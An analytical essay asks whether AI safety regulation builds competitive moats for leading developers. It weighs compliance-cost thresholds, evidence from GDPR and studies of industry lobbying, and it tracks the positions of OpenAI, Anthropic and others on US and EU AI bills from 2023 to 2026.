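Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run tests, keep records and hire auditors, at a cost of $20 million a year regardless of the developer's size. A firm earning $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on compliance, and a firm earning $50 million would spend 40 percent. The small firm would probably close or move abroad, even if nobody intended that.

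Now suppose legislators exempt firms with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $20 million (40%) | Nothing |
| $499 million | $20 million (4%) | Nothing |
| $501 million | $20 million (4%) | $20 million (4%) |
| $50 billion | $20 million (0.04%) | $20 million (0.04%) |

The burden on the newcomer disappears, but a firm that crosses the cut-off by growing from $499 million to $501 million in revenue owes $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in sales to recover that cost. Until its revenue reaches about $600 million, it would have been better off staying just below the cut-off. Some firms might therefore delay their growth or sell themselves to an incumbent. Legislators can ease the jump in cost by phasing in the duties as a firm grows, or by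 giving it a year or two to comply after it crosses the cut-off.

Exemptions like this are common in politics, which complicates the simplest version of the moat claim. Stigler himself observed that small firms have more influence over political decisions than their market share would suggest. Under the 1959 oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily oil input, compared with 3.8 percent for the largest.

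Several AI laws contain a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because it applies to the model rather than the company's revenue, a start-up must comply if it trains a very large model, and a giant company is exempt for its small ones. Regulators can apply the threshold before a model has earned anything, but developers have an incentive to stop training just short of it.

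A fixed compute threshold also becomes stricter or looser over time. If the price of computing power halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years and still exceed the threshold, so the rule will cover smaller firms. Better training methods also let developers achieve the same abilities with fewer operations, so some powerful models will fall below the threshold. Someone has to keep revising it, and companies will lobby whoever does. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) described industry attempts to raise the thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

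For a company that wants to compete with the frontier developers, the cost of training is a much larger barrier than the $20 million compliance cost in the example. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The $20 million is 2 percent of that. One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that it makes no sense to worry about rules keeping newcomers out of a business where a single training run can cost a billion dollars.

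That is a good answer to complaints about paperwork at the frontier, but it doesn't cover every rule or every newcomer. A regulator can refuse or delay a licence however much money the applicant has, and a six-month wait is a serious disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months. A small company that adapts an existing open-weight model spends little on training, so a rule that costs $20 million to comply with could easily be its largest barrier.

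### Evidence from data protection law

Rules written for the public's benefit have reduced competition in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The US requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective is easier for large companies to meet than for small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

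The best measurements from a digital industry concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. For *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used, before and after the law, for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after it took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent, and Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

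Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new apps in the quarters after it took effect. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. They mainly compared the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store at the time could explain some of the difference.

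Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). After GDPR took effect, the weekly number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent. They had only a few months of data from after the change. The comparison would overstate the damage if some investors moved their money from Europe to America, because each move lowers the EU figure and raises the American one.

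These studies are strong evidence that a broad digital regulation can hurt small firms, at least for a while, but weaker evidence about rules for frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including the maker of a free torch app, while a high compute threshold would exempt nearly all AI start-ups. A rule covering every company that uses AI would be more like the GDPR.

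The vendor study may be the most relevant to AI, because it shows that cautious customers can create a moat. A hospital worried about breaking an AI law might choose a famous supplier with a large legal department, even if the law exempts smaller suppliers. The GDPR is also an example of a moat created without regulatory capture. Large American technology companies lobbied against much of it, and some still gained market share.

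### Whether incumbents have a lead to protect

In May 2023 the newsletter *SemiAnalysis* published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer wrote "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Volunteers had been improving LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had leaked two months earlier, and the engineer thought they were doing for hundreds of dollars what Google struggled to do for millions. The engineer wanted Google to learn from the volunteers and work with them.

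The memo was one employee's opinion, and it was too pessimistic about the leaders' prospects. In late 2026 the frontier developers still have the strongest models and earn very large revenues from them. But their lead is short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models. A year later the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still only months behind the strongest public ones. The full gap is wider, because the leading developers have better models they have not released.

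*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been dropping about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year. Staying at the frontier remains expensive, but competitors can soon offer the performance of earlier frontier models at a much lower price.

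A company with a short lead has more reason to want legal protection than one with a long lead. Suppose the best model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month, and rivals catch up after four months. A rule that delays the rivals by another four months would double the value of the lead. If patents already protected the developer for ten years, the same delay would extend its lead by only about 3 percent.

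The conditions that strengthen this motive also make the moat harder to build. People can copy a model's weights across a border in hours, so a licence requirement for American developers might mostly help Chinese ones. New technology can also make an existing legal barrier ineffective. Yandle's example was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly became hard to defend once microwave and satellite links could compete with its wires. The rules that had protected AT&T eventually kept it out of more profitable fields. To protect a lead of a few months, frontier developers would probably need restrictions on open-weight and foreign models, and they would find it hard to ask for those without attracting attention.

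### What studies of AI lobbying have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence on AI policy with experts from government, universities and civil society. They counted an outcome as regulatory capture only if it harmed the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening.

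The expert thought that companies were not yet trying to build regulatory moats because they had not succeeded in selling their products. They have since succeeded, so this doubt is out of date. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This strategy is close to the one in Salop and Scheffman's model.

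The interviews are more useful for learning how companies influence policy than how often they succeed. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews and direct lobbying in 13. Agenda-setting includes steering officials towards particular problems and promoting a company's own safety practices as the standard for everyone. Most experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers interviewed nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they conducted the interviews before the largest lobbying campaigns. They also doubted the sincerity of some people who complain about capture, since investors and rival companies can benefit from the accusation.

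In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 methods, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and found 249 instances of them. The most common argument used to justify these methods was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). The recurring arguments they identified did not include the claim that AI is so dangerous that only licensed companies should build it.

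This fits poorly with the idea that companies mainly use fear to obtain strict rules, but the study has limits. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had assembled because it dealt with capture, and the other 75 all came from Reuters, in selected months between October 2023 and March 2025. Their list of methods is also very broad, since it includes exaggerating a product's abilities and breaking existing laws. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 cases they identified no method in common before discussing their answers. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these methods changed a law.

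Other writers also think that companies usually try to avoid rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use privacy and safety techniques partly to influence how the law applies to them. A company that can point to its own safeguards has a better argument against outside oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but describes technology companies as "remarkably unlikely" to have lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. It gives more weight to the risk that other groups, such as lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, would use the regulator to protect themselves from AI.

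There are still good reasons to expect capture in this industry. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025) points to rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies and those companies' greater knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites this analysis and adds that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance will seek advice from the companies, which are "not disinterested." These arguments explain why AI is vulnerable to capture, but not which kind to expect. A company that controls what a regulator knows could use that power to obtain a rule that excludes its rivals or to avoid one that would restrict its own conduct.

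### Better design as a reply

Defenders of AI regulation usually accept that capture is a risk but deny that it justifies having no rules. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the first international AI safety summit in 2023, makes this argument and notes that some challengers to the big companies were also asking governments to intervene. If the main danger is that companies will weaken or block rules, as most experts in the interview study feared, giving up on rules would give them what they want.

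Legislators can address each way a rule creates a moat. They can exempt small firms from fixed costs, phase in duties so that crossing a threshold adds fewer at once, and update a compute threshold on a published schedule. Requiring developers to register a model is also less likely to exclude anyone than requiring them to get permission. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recommends registration for frontier models, which would at least let governments know who is building what.

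It is harder to stop regulators from depending on companies for knowledge. Wei and colleagues suggest paying for more technical staff in government, funding researchers independently of industry and having outsiders review the rules. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that transparency requirements would be enough. von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, warns that the usual ways of sharing knowledge have drawbacks. For example, lending staff between companies and agencies builds expertise but can leave officials hoping for a job in the industry.

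Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments decide what AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do it. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better methods of oversight. The proposal is meant to keep decisions about values with the public while using private expertise. But regulators might become lenient to attract the companies that pay them, so the government would have to be willing to revoke their licences. Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder whose essay prompted Sacks to accuse the company of seeking regulatory capture. Sacks could call the proposal another attempt at capture, although it would also subject Anthropic to a regulator.

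Stigler's theory suggests a more basic objection: the people designing the safeguards are under the same political pressure as everyone else. He thought it was useless to preach to regulators who favoured an industry, because they would change only when their political support and rewards did. This is a reason to prefer safeguards that don't depend on a regulator's good character. An exemption written into a statute protects a small firm even if the regulator would like to please a large one, and supporters of a rule that expires after five years have to win the argument again to renew it.

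## What AI companies have asked lawmakers for

If the moat claim is right, incumbents should back strict rules, newcomers should oppose them, and the rules as written should fall hardest on small firms. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have debated enough AI bills since 2023 that all three predictions can be checked. The prediction about small firms fails most often, because most of the bills exempted them or gave them lighter duties. The prediction about incumbents often fails too, because OpenAI, Google and Meta have usually resisted strict rules once a legislature came close to adopting them. Anthropic has supported more of these rules than its rivals have, but it has also tried to weaken some.

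### Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also asked for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

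Altman told the senators that a new law should not slow down small companies, researchers or open-source projects, and that the strictest licensing should apply only above a threshold they would not reach. He added that current models did not need a licensing agency, but he wanted one because companies were heading towards AGI. A week later OpenAI repeated in a blog post that developers should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

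This case comes closest to the critics' account, because the company with the best-known product asked for a permit system and justified it with AGI. But the incumbents disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a far older and larger company, testified at the same hearing and argued for rules on particular uses of AI instead of a new agency.

The best-known accusation came in October 2023 from Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called the licensing proposals "massively, colossally dumb". Yann LeCun made a similar charge on X that month against Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Both critics had interests of their own, since Ng runs a fund that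 starts AI companies and LeCun then worked for Meta, which was giving its models away.

Altman's promise to small developers doesn't fully address Ng's criticism. An exemption based on capability protects a small project only while its models are weak. Open-weight models match earlier frontier models within months, so volunteers would soon pass any fixed capability threshold and need a licence. A licence would also be harder for them to get than for a company, because nobody can vouch for how strangers will use a model they download.

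Congress never created the agency, and OpenAI stopped asking for it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the company's open support for licensing as part of a political climate that has since "shifted dramatically". In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI had more rivals than in 2023, and they were closer behind. If it had wanted licences mainly as a barrier to those rivals, it would have had more reason to ask for them. Perhaps Altman saw that a new president and Congress would refuse, but then OpenAI did not care enough about the idea to keep arguing for it.

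### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

A month after Altman's first testimony, TIME magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union for lighter rules. In a September 2022 white paper, the company objected to an amendment to the draft AI Act that could have put its text and image generators in the "high-risk" category, which carries duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself but could be put to high-risk uses. In May 2023, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

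OpenAI could have afforded to comply with those duties more easily than a start-up could, yet it opposed them. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Under their approach, more of the burden would have fallen on the businesses that put a general model to a risky use, many of which are small. That position is self-interested, but it isn't a regulatory moat, because those businesses are the developers' customers rather than their competitors.

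The second prediction holds up better in the case of the EU's AI Act. In late 2023 Mistral, a Paris company only a few months old, lobbied against binding rules for the large models on which other products are built. The French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and it exempts open-source developers below that level from some paperwork.

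The Act still applies well beyond the frontier developers. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies by 1 September 2026, a month after enforcement began. The requests covered copyright and transparency as well as safety.

### State laws in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered versions of those models that another company had spent more than $10 million adapting. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's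 attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI opposed this bill, which it should have welcomed if the moat claim is right. The bill required no licence, and a start-up that spent $90 million on training would have had no obligations under it. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also wrote against it. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including dropping a planned state agency and the power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted several of them, and in August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk gave the bill the clearest support of any head of an AI developer. His company, xAI, was about a year old.

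Start-up investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill, which is consistent with the second prediction. They had an objection that the $100 million threshold did not address. Many start-ups build on open-weight models from companies such as Meta, and if Meta were liable for what other people did with its models, it might stop releasing them. The start-ups would then lose their cheapest supplier, even though no duty in the bill applied to them.

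Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. His official reason was almost the opposite of the moat claim, since he faulted the bill for being too lenient towards small developers.

State legislators then turned to milder bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a shift from liability to transparency, with large developers asked to publish how they assess and reduce risks. California's version, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

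Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it and said the bill would formalise what frontier developers were already doing. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill.

Anthropic's reason for supporting SB 53 fits a strategy that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, in which big companies get the law to require what they already do. But the rivals who would face new costs under this law are other large companies. A newcomer has to publish a few documents, and only if it can afford one of the world's largest training runs.

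New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a $100 million threshold for training costs and penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad and said its fines could endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of its sponsors, replied that the bill didn't apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and a maximum penalty of $3 million. Andreessen Horowitz had again opposed the bill.

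In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists SB 53, RAISE and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, among the measures Anthropic helped pass. His account of RAISE leaves out Clark's criticism of the stronger version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all the state laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

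### Sacks, state laws and campaign money

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Amodei answered in a public statement on 21 October 2025. He said that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups because they are among its most important customers. He also listed areas where the company agreed with the Trump administration, such as expanding the energy supply for data centres.

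Amodei's reply is convincing about SB 53, though he slightly overstated the exemption, since a smaller company that trains a large enough model still has to report on it. The reply is less convincing about what Sacks called a "state regulatory frenzy". An exemption in a California law on frontier models doesn't help an Ohio start-up that sells hiring software if ten other states have rules on automated hiring. But Anthropic had little to do with most of those rules. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, and many dealt with issues unrelated to AGI, such as faked images, chatbots for children, or decisions about jobs and housing.

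Sacks wanted Congress to stop the states through pre-emption, passing a federal law that overrides state law. In May 2025 the House voted for the ten-year ban on state AI laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee then tried to save the ban by requiring states to comply if they wanted federal broadband money. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state bills, while Amodei argued in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was "far too blunt an instrument".

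The administration kept opposing state laws one at a time. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a frontier AI bill in 2026, which died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Broadband Breakfast also reports in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) that Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

The moat claim does not easily explain why a frontier developer would want pre-emption. Replacing fifty state rules with one national rule would save every company money, and it would help a start-up with two lawyers more than a company with two hundred. The ban proposed in 2025 went further and would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. A company that relied on strict rules to keep newcomers out would have opposed it.

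Campaign donors have split along similar lines. In August 2025 a group of political committees called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light, national regulation. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up separate committees with similar aims. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

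Leading the Future reported raising $125 million in 2025, six times Anthropic's gift. It also united the president of a leading incumbent with a venture firm that has money in hundreds of start-ups, though the moat claim would put them on opposite sides. The venture firm has also invested in OpenAI, so its interests aren't purely those of newcomers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what both sides spent on the 2026 midterms.

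### What Anthropic proposed in 2026

Anthropic asked for much more in June 2026, two months after it announced Mythos, a model better than any before it at finding security flaws in software. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency had been the right policy when the risks were vague but was no longer enough. He wanted the government to require testing of frontier models before release and to have the power to block any that fail, much as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and thought even more aggressive rules might be needed later.

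According to Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is ten times lower than California's, so more models would cross it, but developers below both the revenue and spending thresholds would be exempt. The spending test would cover a start-up with billions from investors and no sales, which the revenue test in SB 53 would place in the lighter category.

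Anthropic's proposed framework would require a covered developer to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial ties to it. Anthropic suggested a system of ratings and assignments to stop companies from shopping for the most lenient evaluator. It wanted Congress to override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its framework.

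On paper, this matches the first prediction and not the third, because an incumbent asked for strict rules and exempted nearly every smaller developer. Large developers of open-weight models would have more cause to complain. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their model weights, which is hard to reconcile with publishing them. A regulator's power to block models could also affect these developers more. A regulator can order Anthropic to switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious regulator might refuse to allow its release.

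Critics made the accusation of regulatory capture more forcefully in September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, replied in a blog post that the plan looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. Mills quotes him as worrying that "market-dominant" companies would "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone else.

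Revenue thresholds don't answer Gomez's objection, which was more about who writes the standards than what they cost. A small company exempt from a law today may still have to meet its standard when the company grows, or when cautious customers demand it. Groups that want much tougher regulation share Gomez's concern. In September ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to make sure the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards.

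A leak in October gave critics a better argument. Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, and it was weaker than the framework the company had announced in June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, and singles out three parts of it:

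- Evaluators could certify themselves, and the government could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete to offer the least bothersome audit.
- To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking would do to the developer and its users.
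- The bill would override SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law, all of which Anthropic had backed, and would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its treatment of company security and automated research, but that business interests had prevailed over safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected Anthropic feared that the government might use its powers against the company in particular. Anthropic had reason to fear this after its conflicts with the Trump administration.

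The draft counts against Anthropic's reputation for consistency, but it is poor evidence of a regulatory moat. Cheap, self-certified audits and a hard-to-use blocking power would burden newcomers very little. If industry influence shaped this bill, it made the rules weaker, which is what most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues had feared.

Six weeks later Amodei changed direction again. On 30 November, with Democrats about to take control of both houses of Congress, he published five principles for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as an early outline, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises them. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models,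 and the government could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier developer with roughly the access of an employee. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The last two principles could protect the leaders or help their rivals catch up, depending on their design. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of a rival. A law that slows only the company with the most capable model would let the rival catch up, while one that holds every company to the same rate of improvement would keep Anthropic ahead for as long as the law lasts. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a developer may use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to help build the next one. As worded, that would slow a leader more than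 a follower whose model only matched existing ones.

Anthropic has already accepted some of these costs. Stanton reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on future ones, and that it postponed training its next model from November to January. Anthropic also works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost it little. Competitors that had not let evaluators in would have to change more, which would raise their costs in the way Salop and Scheffman described. But those rivals are companies like Google and xAI, not newcomers.

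One part of the November plan would help Anthropic more directly. Amodei wants to keep China from catching up during a slowdown by blocking chip sales to China, stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic's cheapest competitors are Chinese, and these measures would hold them back while American law slowed Anthropic. Amodei's security argument may well be right, but the company's commercial interest is easiest to see in this part of the plan.

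### The bills in Congress

Congress has written several bills of its own. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that it was worse than no law.

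The draft excluded small developers by counting a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California and New York apply no such minimum to their basic duties. Companies with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish safety frameworks, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

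In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier section into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept duties that vary with a developer's size, including audits and incident reporting. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" at the front. The bill also narrowed the pre-emption of state law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the bill, says it would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally let states regulate how people use AI.

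None of this became law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. A Senate draft reported the same week would let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

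By early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the companies that most wanted pre-emption are now further from getting it.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest of these proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, hold developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and allow the regulator to limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states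 in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023, and Schiff has been open about listening to the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he was "glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" and praised the idea of independent monitors inside the companies. Amodei had proposed such monitors the day before. Wei and colleagues would call this agenda-setting. It shows how quickly a company's suggestion can reach a senator who drafts bills, though it doesn't show that Schiff was wrong to like the idea.

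Licensing could also create an unintended moat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a blueprint for compulsory testing, warns that the government's testing centre would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It counts roughly five current frontier developers. If the centre can handle only five and a sixth company applies, the sixth may have to wait. An exemption for small firms would not help this newcomer, because it would have just grown large enough to compete.

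### A barrier that doesn't depend on AGI

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, summarised in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that American companies, from start-ups to Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called this a security risk that could take years to undo, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

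If Congress followed this advice, American developers would lose their cheapest competitors in part of the market. Start-ups that build on Chinese models would have to switch or give up government customers. Few of the safety bills would exclude competitors so directly. The argument for this exclusion is based on distrust of China, with no mention of AGI, and the same distrust has been used for years to justify trade barriers in other industries. OpenAI made a related request in March 2025, urging the government to consider restricting Chinese models and describing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled.

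The report doesn't favour the frontier developers in every respect, since it also recommends building up American open-weight models, which would compete with the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. But a legislator who worries about moats should look at security restrictions as closely as at safety rules. A company could ask for protection from foreign rivals on security grounds, which many voters already accept, without having to convince anyone that its own product might threaten human survival.

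### How the cases compare

| Case | Position of leading developers | Position of newcomers and their investors | Treatment of small firms | Moat claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, 2023 | OpenAI for, IBM against | Ng against | Exempt below a capability level | Mostly fits |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties | Mistral against binding rules | Heaviest model duties start at 10²⁵ operations | Mostly contradicts |
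| SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously for | Start-up investors against, Musk for | Exempt below $100 million in training costs | Contradicts |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic for; OpenAI sought other ways to comply | Andreessen Horowitz against | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue | Mixed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic critical at first, later for | Andreessen Horowitz against | Similar to SB 53 after changes | Mixed |
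| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI sought relief from state bills; Anthropic against the ban | Andreessen Horowitz for pre-emption | Would remove rules for everyone | Contradicts |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic for | Cohere critical of the later campaign | Exempt unless revenue or research spending is very high | Mixed |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Anthropic sought weaker rules | No clear division | Light duties for all | Contradicts |
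| Anthropic's principles, November 2026 | Anthropic for | No clear division yet | Aimed at frontier developers | Mixed |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Anthropic supports several of the same ideas | No clear division yet | FRONTIER's duties vary with size | Too early to say |
| House report on Chinese models | OpenAI made a related request in 2025 | Start-ups would lose cheap models | No exemption for size | Fits, without AGI |

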